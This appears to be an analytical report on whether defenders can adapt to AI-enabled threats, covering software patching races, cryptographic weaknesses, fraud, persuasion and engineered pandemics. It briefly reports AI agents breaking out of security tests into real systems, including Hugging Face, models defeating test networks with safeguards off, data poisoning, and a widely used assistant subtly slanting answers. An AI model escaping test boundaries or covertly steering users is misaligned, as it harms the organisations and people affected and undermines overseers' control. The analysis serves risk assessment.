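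The evidence is somewhat better for how long it takes to get from a working defence to protection for most people, because it comes from more than one case. Spam filters took three to seven years, while Google's login codes still covered fewer than a tenth of active accounts after about seven. More than half of calls were signed about five years after phone companies began deploying the technology, though this did not yet give full protection. For a similar threat, a modeller could reasonably start with a range of three to ten years and allow for much longer. A single company that controls the vulnerable product might protect most users in months. The range provides almost no evidence about threats unlike these, such as an engineered disease.

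## Can software defenders keep pace with AI that finds flaws?

Software makers can respond to a threat faster than phone companies did to robocalls, because a company that fixes a flaw can send the same update to every customer. But AI now helps people find flaws faster than many organisations can install the updates. In 2025, before the largest increase in AI-assisted discovery, organisations were installing more updates than ever but were already falling behind.

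### How long each step takes

The race starts when someone finds a flaw in a program that could let an intruder in. If the finder reports it, the vendor writes a patch to correct it and publishes a notice describing it. Every organisation that uses the program then has to install the patch. Meanwhile, attackers try to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. They may have found the flaw before the vendor did or learned of it from the notice.

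AI has most visibly sped up the discovery of flaws. According to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026), researchers and vendors disclosed 100,000 flaws between January and mid-November 2026. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025.

There doesn't seem to be a representative figure for how long vendors take to write patches, but some are struggling. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that backlogs have forced some flaw-reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in other people's software. When Garrity wrote, only 126 of Anthropic's 23,019 reported findings had led to published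 notices. Vendors may have been slow to deal with the rest, or many of those findings may not have mattered.

The later steps are better measured. Verizon's annual report on data breaches, summarised by CyberScoop, covers how long organisations take to install patches. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses some of the data behind Verizon's report, over a billion records from the security company Qualys. Garrity's figures on attackers come from another security company, VulnCheck.

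| Measure | Previous figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to install a patch fully (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |
| Flaws on a US government danger list that organisations fixed completely (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
| Copies of those flaws still open after 28 days (Qualys) | 27% in 2024 | 35% in 2025 |
| Median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in early 2026 |
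| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 29% in 2025 | 23% in early 2026 |

Attackers used nearly a quarter of the exploited flaws before most organisations could have installed a patch, although the medians of 43 and 80 days might suggest that defenders usually finish first. Google's average is more alarming. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the mean time to exploit a flaw as 63 days in 2018. Google Cloud now puts it at minus seven days, which means that attackers on average strike a week before the patch comes out. The mean can differ greatly from the median, since a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months would pull it down.

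These exploit times also leave out the flaws that attackers never use, which are the great majority. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws was 1.4% of the number disclosed. Disclosures rose 45% from the previous six months, but newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same as in earlier periods. Garrity concluded that AI's effect had been real but modest.

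That conclusion may already be out of date. VulnCheck had counted 495 newly exploited flaws by the end of June, and in mid-November a colleague of Garrity's put the number for 2026 at 1,363. If the two counts are comparable, attackers began exploiting new flaws at more than twice the rate in the second half of the year. Rapid7, which also sells security products, had already reported that the number of serious new flaws being exploited doubled from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025.

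Garrity also found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. This is reassuring about flaws that researchers find and report, but it is weak evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI, because attackers have no reason to report them.

The figures on installation predate most of the surge in AI-assisted discovery. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data end in October 2025. Even so, the Qualys records show defenders fixing more but falling further behind. The number of flawed copies they had to fix grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. The number they fixed within 28 days grew by about 59%, so the number still open more than doubled, from about 80 million to 184 million. Some of this growth may only reflect Qualys monitoring more machines. Abbasi, whose company sells automation and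 so has an interest in the conclusion, argues that patching by hand has reached its limit. The figures do lend that claim some support.

In response, US authorities now advise organisations to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer gives defenders time to prepare before most attackers have a new capability, but governments can't make it last indefinitely. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that building the most capable model costs more each year, while the cost of matching any past model falls. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

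Suppose it costs $100 million to train a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, and that this cost falls by two thirds each year. After four years it would be about $1.2 million, which many more groups could afford. If any of these groups published its model's weights, everyone else could copy them for almost nothing.

Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors who at first had to watch only a few enrichment plants would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious users by controlling chips, weights and safeguards. She does favour temporarily delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities and forecasting them earlier, since both give defenders more time.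 But she warns that defenders could still have too little time, for instance if a new technique suddenly made models that are already public much better at hacking.

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about six months to a year. This estimate is for Chinese models on general benchmarks, and some of the newest were competitive on particular tasks, so the lag in hacking ability could be shorter.

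Six months is about four times the median installation time. If defenders used a frontier model to find a flaw as soon as the model came out, and the vendor took two months to write a patch, a typical organisation would install it more than two months before attackers had an equivalent open model. Some organisations would still not be ready. About 9% of the flawed copies in the Qualys data, or 47 million, had no prospect of a fix soon.

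A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the vendor fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Google has observed hackers using language models to do this. They don't need to wait for next year's open models, so the adaptation buffer helps defenders find flaws first but helps them much less once the patch is public.

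AI developers have tried to extend defenders' lead by giving them strong models early. Mozilla had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Rescorla doubts that Mozilla's experience shows what most software makers can expect, because attackers with similar tools would probably find the same flaws before patches were in place. OpenAI also initially limited the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

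The UK AI Security Institute's tests give some idea of how quickly attackers' tools are improving. In April 2026, a model beat one of the institute's small, weakly defended simulated company networks, the first time a model had beaten any of its simulated company networks. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network during these attacks, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given them extra access. A real security team might have stopped them, though agents that broke out of other tests have got into real companies' systems. If open models stay six months to a year behind closed ones, attackers could download models with similar abilities between about June and December 2027.

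Over 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes their open letter as describing a "limited window" for strengthening defences, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the letter also calls it the "defenders' window". AI models built by some of the signatories will close this window.

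### A queue of unpatched flaws

Early access gives defenders a head start, but they also need enough capacity to patch what they find. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model this by treating unpatched flaws as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and each one leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it, whichever happens first:

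*N(t + 1) = N(t) + V(t) − N_d(t) − N_l(t)*

Here *N(t)* is the number of open flaws at time *t*, which Yun and colleagues call the attack surface. *V(t)* is the number of new flaws, *N_d(t)* is the number that defenders patch, and *N_l(t)* is the number that attackers exploit. *N(t)* can't fall below zero.

In the simplest version of the model, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch only 2.5, however long the queue of unpatched flaws is. Attackers succeed more often when the queue is longer, because they have more ways in. The queue therefore grows until attackers are exploiting the other 2.5 flaws per unit of time.

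Yun and colleagues then suppose that AI makes everything four times faster, or everything except patching.

| | New flaws | Patching capacity | Expected attack surface | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 42.48% | 2.06 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 42.48% | 8.24 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 80.54% | 13.23 |

The attack surface is a percentage of a reference length, so only the comparison between rows matters. The other columns are rates per unit of time.

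When both sides use AI, everything happens four times as fast. The organisation has as many open flaws at any moment as it did before. Attackers also still exploit 41% of the flaws that arrive, but 20 now arrive for every five that used to, so there are four times as many break-ins. An assessor who measured only the number of open flaws would wrongly conclude that defenders had cancelled out the effect of AI.

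Defenders would have to patch almost 18 of every 20 new flaws to bring exploits back to 2.06. That is about seven times their original capacity, even though attackers are only four times as fast as before.

The exploit rates in the table are somewhat too low. If five flaws arrive and defenders can patch at most 2.5, attackers must eventually exploit at least the other 2.5, or the queue would grow forever. By the same calculation, the minimum is 10 exploits when both sides use AI and 17.5 when only attackers do. Correcting the rates leaves the comparison between the three cases much the same.

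The subtraction also shows that when defenders are already overloaded, as they are here, the number of flaws people find affects the harm more than how fast attackers can exploit each one. In the attackers-only case, flaws arrive four times as fast and attackers also exploit them more quickly. If attackers only exploited the original five flaws more quickly, they would shorten the queue but still exploit about 2.5 per unit of time.

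Defenders gain a lot when they can patch flaws about as fast as they arrive. In another example, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time. Attackers exploit about 84 of them if defenders can patch 10 in that time, about seven if they can patch 100, and fewer than one if they can patch 200. An extra programmer may therefore achieve little at a badly overloaded company and a great deal at one that has almost caught up.

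The model's absolute numbers are unrealistic, with attackers using 41 in every 100 flaws when in reality they use one or two. One reason is that Yun and colleagues treat all flaws as equally important, while real defenders can patch the most dangerous first. Patching times also vary much less in the simple version of the model than in practice. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long delays were fairly common, so a burst of new flaws could lengthen the queue for a long time.

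Assuming that patching capacity is fixed also assumes that defenders don't adapt. Yun and colleagues then tested an algorithm that adjusts the patching rate as the queue changes, within a limited budget and with a penalty for large adjustments. In simulations, it cut successful exploits by up to 55% compared with fixed defences. On the open-source data, it reduced the average number of open flaws by more than 90% without raising the overall budget. A real company would find it harder to reassign programmers this freely, but the result suggests that defenders could do much better with the staff they have.

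How long the extra harm lasts depends on whether the supply of flaws runs out. Rescorla cites an argument, based on Mozilla's experience with Mythos, that flaws are finite, so AI tools will eventually help developers remove them. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and nobody adds more. If AI makes both attackers and defenders four times as fast, attackers still exploit about 410 of the flaws, but in a quarter of the time. The total harm is the same, but the yearly harm is temporarily four times as high. But developers keep adding flaws as they write new code, and Rescorla expects attackers to be ahead in the short term.

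Developers can also reduce new flaws by rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. This used to take too much work, but programmers using an Anthropic model recently moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to the safer language Rust in less than two weeks. If such rewrites halved the number of new flaws when both sides use AI, from 20 to 10, defenders could patch them as fast as they arrived. At the rates Yun and colleagues give, exploits would then fall to less than one per unit of time, below the level without AI. But few people can carefully review so much AI-written code, which may have flaws of its own.

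### The cost of patching in a hurry

Organisations that have to patch within days have less time to test. A series of outages in November 2026 made this drawback more visible. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for over four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had failures the following week.

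The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. The NSA outage has the clearest link to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems there had not come back online as expected after staff patched flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites. AI had helped find those flaws. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft attributed its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, but that the company did not explain what the fix was for.

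Security experts told Reuters that hurried patching was probably a major factor in the outages. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. This is plausible, but one official's account of one outage is not enough evidence to blame patching for all of them. Some of the failures may have been ordinary bugs that drew more attention because they happened close together.

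If hurried patches cause outages, those outages are an adaptation cost. A hospital that installs a patch overnight may prevent a break-in but lose access to its records for a morning.

Organisations can reduce this risk by rushing only the patches that matter most. According to VulnCheck, about 73 flaws were disclosed in 2026 for each one that attackers were known to have used. A firm that rushed every patch would therefore put its own systems at risk about 73 times for each flaw known to be used in attacks. The US guidance on three-day patching therefore gives priority to flaws that attackers are already using, can exploit automatically or can reach from the internet. Some organisations also try to predict which flaws attackers will use. In 2025 defenders in the Qualys data patched 63.7 million copies before the government listed the flaws as exploited, 30% more than the year before. But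 the total number of copies grew faster, so the share patched this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

### Replacing cryptography before an attack

Defenders can sometimes begin adapting before anyone is harmed. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so patching a single program won't fix them. The companies told the US government before making the announcement and are keeping their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

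Earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other improved on existing attacks against a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use.

A replacement for the weak cryptography already existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published standards designed to withstand future quantum computers, and these rely on different mathematics without the newly found weaknesses. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who said in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, since a move to new algorithms was already under way. Defenders were lucky that an unrelated threat had prompted them to develop an alternative, so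 a modeller shouldn't assume that a replacement will exist for the next weakness.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. That may leave little spare time. If another developer is six months to a year behind them, it could find the same weaknesses in the second half of 2027, or somewhat earlier, since the two companies made their discoveries in the months before the announcement. Both companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

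The government has urged everyone else to speed up too. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, promised to help organisations and governments make the change. Large cloud companies can switch many customers at once, but a hospital may have medical devices that can't run the new algorithms and would be expensive to replace early.

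Secrecy makes the discovery harder to repeat, but it also makes the response less efficient. The companies didn't name the weak algorithms, so a hospital can't tell which of its devices to replace first. If one of the weaknesses makes encrypted messages readable, new cryptography can't protect those that someone has already recorded.

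## When should an AI threat model assume adaptation, and when do speed or scale rule it out?

Adaptation can be slow. Email users waited years for good spam filters, and hospitals may take as long to replace devices that rely on weak cryptography. A threat model can reasonably assume adaptation when a response is likely to arrive before the harm has grown much and people can recover from the damage done by then. Mass fraud mostly meets those conditions, but an engineered pandemic does not. Mass persuasion may or may not meet them, depending on how many rival groups have the technology and whether the public knows about it.

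### Growth against delay

The following rule is an original illustration, not a published model. Harm starts at *h* per month and doubles every *D* months. A response that protects most people arrives *L* months after the first harm. By then, monthly harm has grown by a factor of 2^(L/D), and the total so far is:

*H = h × (D / ln 2) × (2^(L/D) − 1)*

Here ln 2 is about 0.69. Suppose attackers hit 100 firms a month at first, the rate doubles every 12 months, and the response time *L* is 36 months. The monthly rate grows eightfold, and attackers hit about 12,100 firms before the response arrives. If defenders get 12 months' warning and start work at once, *L* falls to 24 months and the total to about 5,200. If they ignore the warning, the total stays at about 12,100.

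If the rate doubled every month instead, attackers could reach a million exposed firms in about 13 months. In practice they would slow down as they ran out of new targets, but they would still reach nearly all of them within two years, so the response would come too late with or without the warning.

The ratio of the response time *L* to the doubling time of harm *D* matters more than either alone. If *L* is shorter than *D*, the response arrives before monthly harm has doubled, and a forecast that assumes adaptation will be roughly right. If *L* is ten times *D*, monthly harm grows about a thousandfold first, so the same forecast would be badly wrong even if the response eventually worked perfectly.

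Harm grows exponentially with the delay before a defence reaches most people, so moderate uncertainty about the delay becomes huge uncertainty about the harm. Earlier cases suggest that a working defence takes three to ten years to reach most people. If the harm doubles every year, a three-year delay means 12,100 firms are harmed, and a ten-year delay means about 1.8 million are. The delay is longer if nobody has invented the defence yet.

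Modellers should estimate *D* from the harm itself, since AI capabilities can improve much faster than harm grows. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It also estimated that criminals could run nearly all the campaigns it studied, including disinformation and voice-cloning fraud, on consumer hardware. But reported US losses from internet crime rose only 26% in 2025. Something other than computing cost must be limiting fraudsters, such as banks' checks or the difficulty of moving stolen money.

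*D* is also not the interval between one AI model and the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between important new capabilities with the time it takes to assess them and respond. According to the paper, safeguards may be adequate even if capabilities arrive faster than responses, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour or developers may delay deployment until they have better controls.

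The rule covers only the harm done before the response arrives, but few responses end the harm. If a countermeasure blocks 80% of attacks and attempts keep doubling every year, monthly harm returns to its old level after about 28 months. Defenders have to keep improving their countermeasures to hold harm steady.

### Why people may respond late or not at all

The rule takes the delay as given. In April 2016, Schubert updated *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* with five conditions that make people more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster. The last column of the table relates them to the rule.

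| Condition | Schubert's examples | Likely effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster comes too fast for people to react | None given | *D* is short |
| People can't tell whether it will happen, or can't easily observe it | The 2008 financial crisis, possibly human-level AI | The response starts late, so *L* is longer |
| People can see it, but other concerns seem more urgent | Climate change | Warnings go unused, so *L* is longer |
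| Conflict or free-riding gets in the way | The First World War, climate change | *L* is longer, or the response never covers everyone |
| The problem is technically harder than people first thought | None given | *L* is longer, or more residual harm remains |

Speed, poor visibility and low salience keep people from recognising the danger in time. Even when people recognise it, conflict and technical difficulty can stop them from countering it. A modeller who has evidence only that the public is worried about a threat therefore still needs to assess whether conflict or technical difficulty could prevent an effective response.

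People can also hear about a threat without understanding it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Lambert (2026) writes in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that many people he met during a few weeks' break had heard about the incident but didn't know what to make of it. This evidence is anecdotal, but people who don't know what an incident means for them have no reason to respond by changing their passwords or how they vote.

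The essay *Always Account for Adaptation* argues that many warnings about AI underestimate how much people will change their behaviour, but that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are secret, concentrated and sudden. People can't prepare for a capability they don't know about. If only one group has it, no rival can use it to expose or counter that group. And if it develops suddenly, nobody can practise on weaker versions first.

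The author argues that such a situation would be hard to sustain, because using a capability aggressively tends to reveal it. This is a good argument about persuasion or fraud, where victims eventually tell each other what happened, but it is weaker for spying. Someone who found a way to read encrypted messages could do so for years without raising suspicion.

The essay also notes that the three conditions are correlated. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of all three occurring together would be 1 in 1,000 if they were independent and 1 in 10 if they always coincided. A laboratory that made a sudden breakthrough would probably be the only one to have it, at least briefly, and might well keep it quiet, so the chance is probably much higher than 1 in 1,000.

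### First events, simultaneous threats and people left out

The rule adds up harm, so it treats many small losses as equivalent to one large one. But defenders can learn from small losses, as they did with spam. If the first successful attack could start a pandemic or disable a national power grid for months, defenders would have no small losses to learn from.

Endogenous models also fail for the first event, because they generate no response until there are losses to respond to. Only defences built in advance can limit that event, and a modeller should count them only if they exist or someone has already paid for them.

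Smaller incidents can sometimes give people the practice they would otherwise lack before a major attack. *Always Account for Adaptation* discusses data poisoning, in which someone puts text online in the hope that AI companies will train their models on it. If poisoning were easy, advertisers would use it to promote products and activists would use it to promote causes. AI companies would then have to fix the problem, or customers would learn not to trust the models. A hostile state that later tried to corrupt the world's coding assistants would find people already wary. The argument is convincing when petty attackers have the same tools as dangerous ones, but it doesn't apply to an attack that only a state can carry out and that the state saves for a war.

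Defenders have to divide their time among threats that arrive together. For example, three threats might each start at 100 cases a month and double yearly, and a security team might need a year to deal with each. Assessing each threat separately assumes that three teams work in parallel, in which case there would be about 5,200 cases in total before all the responses were in place. If one team took the threats in turn, there would be about 19,000.

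Average losses can also hide people the response doesn't reach. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, people aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, about 60% more than in 2024. Subtracting their losses from the FBI's totals leaves an increase of about 12% for everyone else. At those rates, losses would double in about 18 months for older people and in about six years for the rest. One year's change can't establish a trend, but a single national doubling time would hide this difference.

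### Does AI spread slowly enough for people to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that society will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the economic and social effects to take decades, however quickly the methods improve, because people have to change their habits and firms have to reorganise.

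Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. It hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, although it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They expect regulation and testing to keep adoption especially slow in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

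Lambert still called AI a "rounding error in everyday life" in September 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but maintain that society will change only as fast as people and organisations do.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the case for slow diffusion and the two main replies from those who expect rapid change. The first is that people are already adopting AI much faster than they adopted electricity. The second is that future systems might be able to overcome the obstacles to their own deployment, which would make the history of earlier technologies a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the comparison of adoption speeds, since someone who tries a free chatbot twice a month has not adopted it the way a factory adopted the electric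 motor.

Events in 2026 support the faster view for some kinds of attack. In eight months, AI models went from beating a small, weakly defended test network to breaking into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. An attacker who downloads such a model doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a medical regulator.

Slow diffusion could even make matters worse, because the hospitals, banks and governments that are slow to adopt AI also have to adopt the new defences. If organisational change takes decades, *L* could be very long, while a few dozen criminals can change their methods in a week. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore gives little reason to assume that defences will arrive in time, although it does give good reason to doubt forecasts of overnight economic transformation.

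Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators might intervene too late if adoption were very rapid, though they had seen no such case in consequential tasks by 2025. They exclude military AI from their analysis. They want governments to invest in resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues now call the most neglected part of society's defences. The main disagreement is about whether AI will speed up everything else, including its own development. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems recursively improving themselves.

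*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) considers what might happen if AI did much of AI R&D. Defensive research could speed up too, but human and institutional responses might not. AI might write a patch in an hour, while a hospital waited until its next maintenance window to install it. If so, *D* would shrink much more than *L*.

### Mass fraud

US losses from internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to the FBI. That is a doubling time of about 26 months over the whole period, or about 36 months at the slower pace of 2025. At those rates, annual losses would grow by a factor of 2 to 2.6 if a new defence took three years to reach most people, and by a factor of 10 to 25 if it took ten years.

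The upper end, with fraud losses 25 times as high as in 2025, is hard to believe. Losses would exceed $500 billion a year, and banks and legislators would almost certainly have acted long before then, if only by delaying large payments. Fraud does its damage through many separate thefts, which gives defenders time to respond and evidence to work from. A forecast several years ahead should therefore include adaptation, with a lag of a few years.

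These doubling times already reflect defenders' efforts, so they may understate how fast losses would grow if nobody responded. They also cover all internet crime. The FBI has published AI-related losses for only one year, so nobody can yet calculate their growth rate from its figures.

Some responses are already quick. Since 2024, the FBI has been looking for people who are currently being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams and warning them. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI has notified more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by more than $500 million, or about $62,000 per person. That saving depends on a guess about how much more those victims would have paid. Even if the guess is right, the saving is small compared with the $8.6 billion that Americans lost to investment fraud in 2025 alone, so the difficulty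 is finding enough victims in time.

Criminals adapt as well. In *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025*, Strozniak (2026) reports that complaints about phishing and spoofing fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, while total losses from internet crime rose by two thirds. A model of phishing alone would have shown an improvement and left out the losses from other crimes. In *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*, Adams (2026) describes a similar pattern at Adyen, a Dutch payments company. Adyen saw payments crime decline overall but warned that it was moving into forms that are harder to spot, including "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute purchases they really made.

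Adaptation to fraud is also expensive. Randall (2026), in *AI-assisted fraud costs US financial firms $5.47 per dollar lost*, reports that the figure has risen from $4.00. A forecast that counted only stolen money would leave out most of what fraud costs these firms, about $4.47 per dollar lost if the total includes the lost dollar itself. PYMNTS's *Fraud Becomes a Bigger Cost of Running a Neobank* (2026) finds that digital-only banks are spending far more on prevention while their fraud losses continue to rise. The spending may still help, because losses might have risen faster without it.

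### Mass persuasion

Nobody has a good measure of the harm from AI persuasion, so there is no doubling time to put into the rule. Experiments do show that AI can change people's minds. Puri cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which open models with as few as seven billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, were more politically persuasive than a human control group. He also cites a study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 was more persuasive than people who had an incentive to persuade.

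Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that we can learn much about dangerous persuasion from such results. In one set of tests they cite, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim or, at most, give up a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They may well be right about persuading someone to empty a savings account. But a voter gives up almost nothing by changing a vote, so their prediction does not cover one of the cases that worry people most.

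*Always Account for Adaptation* gives a reason to expect people to adjust to AI persuasion. If AI can argue equally convincingly for any claim, true or false, then a convincing argument is no longer evidence that a claim is true. People would instead rely on their own experience, their friends and experts they trust, as they mostly do already. They could also hear the opposing case from a rival's AI, or ask their own AI for it. The paper compares this with advertising, which people have learned to discount.

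One reader found this much too optimistic, because many people have no idea how good the models are. The reader describes a streamer who played an AI-generated quiz and kept praising the writing, while only one other viewer seemed to notice that it was AI-written. The reader also says that Reddit posts often stay popular after the top comments have exposed them as AI-written. The blogger Dynomight, whom the essay answers, thinks AI could be very persuasive by working its way into the circles of people whom others trust. The essay replies that competing AIs would have an incentive to expose one another.

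That reply depends on people hearing from several independent AIs. If one company's assistant gave slightly slanted answers to hundreds of millions of people, asking it for a second opinion would not protect them. The slant might also be too small for any one user to notice but large enough to decide a close election. A modeller could reasonably assume that people will adapt to open campaigns by rival groups, though this will put honest strangers with good arguments at some disadvantage. The model should assume little adaptation to hidden influence through a widely used assistant unless outsiders regularly test the assistant for bias and publish what they find.

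### An engineered pandemic

With a contagious disease, *D* can be a few days. In March 2020, deaths from COVID-19 in Britain and the United States doubled about every three days, while developing a vaccine took most of a year. China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, and researchers published the genome of the virus on 11 January. The first person outside a trial received a fully tested vaccine on 8 December, 332 days after the genome was published. That was far faster than for any previous new disease, but it took until about November 2021 for half the world's population to get a first dose.

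The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut vaccine development time to 100 days. The table shows how much daily infections would grow during each delay if they doubled every week, and if precautions slowed the doubling to every four weeks.

| Time to first vaccine | Doubling every week | Doubling every four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 332 days | Nearly everyone exposed catches it first | About 3,700-fold |
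| 100 days | About 20,000-fold | About 12-fold |

A faster vaccine and slower spread together make a very large difference, but neither is enough alone. Early detection also helps. If infections double every week, detecting the outbreak four weeks earlier means the response begins when there are a sixteenth as many infections.

A pandemic model should include public caution, as SEIRb does, because people will not wait passively for a vaccine. *Always Account for Adaptation* recounts a personal forecast from early March 2020 that COVID-19 would sweep through Western countries, overwhelm hospitals and kill millions. Instead, most governments reacted within weeks, many of them aggressively, and hospitals mostly coped.

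But the response still left a great deal of harm. The World Health Organization estimates that there were nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, though COVID-19 killed fewer than one in 100 of the people it infected. Precautions also closed schools and businesses, and they faded whenever deaths fell. People would presumably be more careful with a deadlier disease, but hospitals and power stations would still need staff. Caution can allow time to build a lasting defence, and the time needed depends on what governments and companies had ready beforehand.

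An engineered disease could also spread further before people become cautious. People grow afraid when they see serious illness and death, so they react later to a disease that spreads for longer before making people seriously ill. If infections double every week and the first deaths come three weeks after infection, infections will have grown eightfold before anyone is frightened. An outbreak that began in ten cities instead of one would start more than three weeks further along.

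Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against existing bioterrorism, such as restrictions on dangerous materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI. They are right about the kind of defence, but AI could change how much of it is needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists DNA synthesis screening, in which companies check orders for dangerous genetic sequences. If screening and other controls stopped 90% of attempts, the chance of at least one getting through would rise from 10% with a single attempt to 65% with ten independent attempts.

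The number of attempts depends on motives as well as abilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that a capability that favours attackers could still be stable if using it would be catastrophic. A government might hesitate to release a disease that would spread to its own people, but a small group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would not.

For the first engineered outbreak, a threat model should count existing mask stockpiles and monitoring, and vaccine factories that can already switch production. It can also assume that public caution will temporarily slow the spread, provided it includes the drawbacks of that caution. It should count a screening law or vaccine programme that governments would probably create after a disaster only when forecasting the second outbreak.

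### Three estimates instead of one

Modellers can show their assumptions about adaptation by reporting three estimates. A fixed-defender estimate keeps today's defences, a lagged estimate adds a response after a stated delay, and a fully adapted estimate includes that response from the start. The table applies all three to the earlier example over five years, with attacks starting at 100 a month and doubling every year. The countermeasure blocks 80% of attacks and costs as much per month as 300 successful attacks. An extra row shows the effect of a year's warning.

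| Estimate | Successful attacks | Adaptation cost, in equivalent attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed defenders | 53,700 | 0 | 53,700 |
| Lagged, response after 36 months | 20,400 | 7,200 | 27,600 |
| Lagged, response after 24 months | 14,900 | 10,800 | 25,700 |
| Fully adapted from the start | 10,700 | 18,000 | 28,700 |

The difference between the fixed and lagged estimates shows how much the forecast depends on people responding. The difference between the lagged and fully adapted estimates shows how much harm an earlier response could prevent. If the second difference is large and the harm is irreversible, decision-makers should fund preparation now instead of relying on the lagged estimate.

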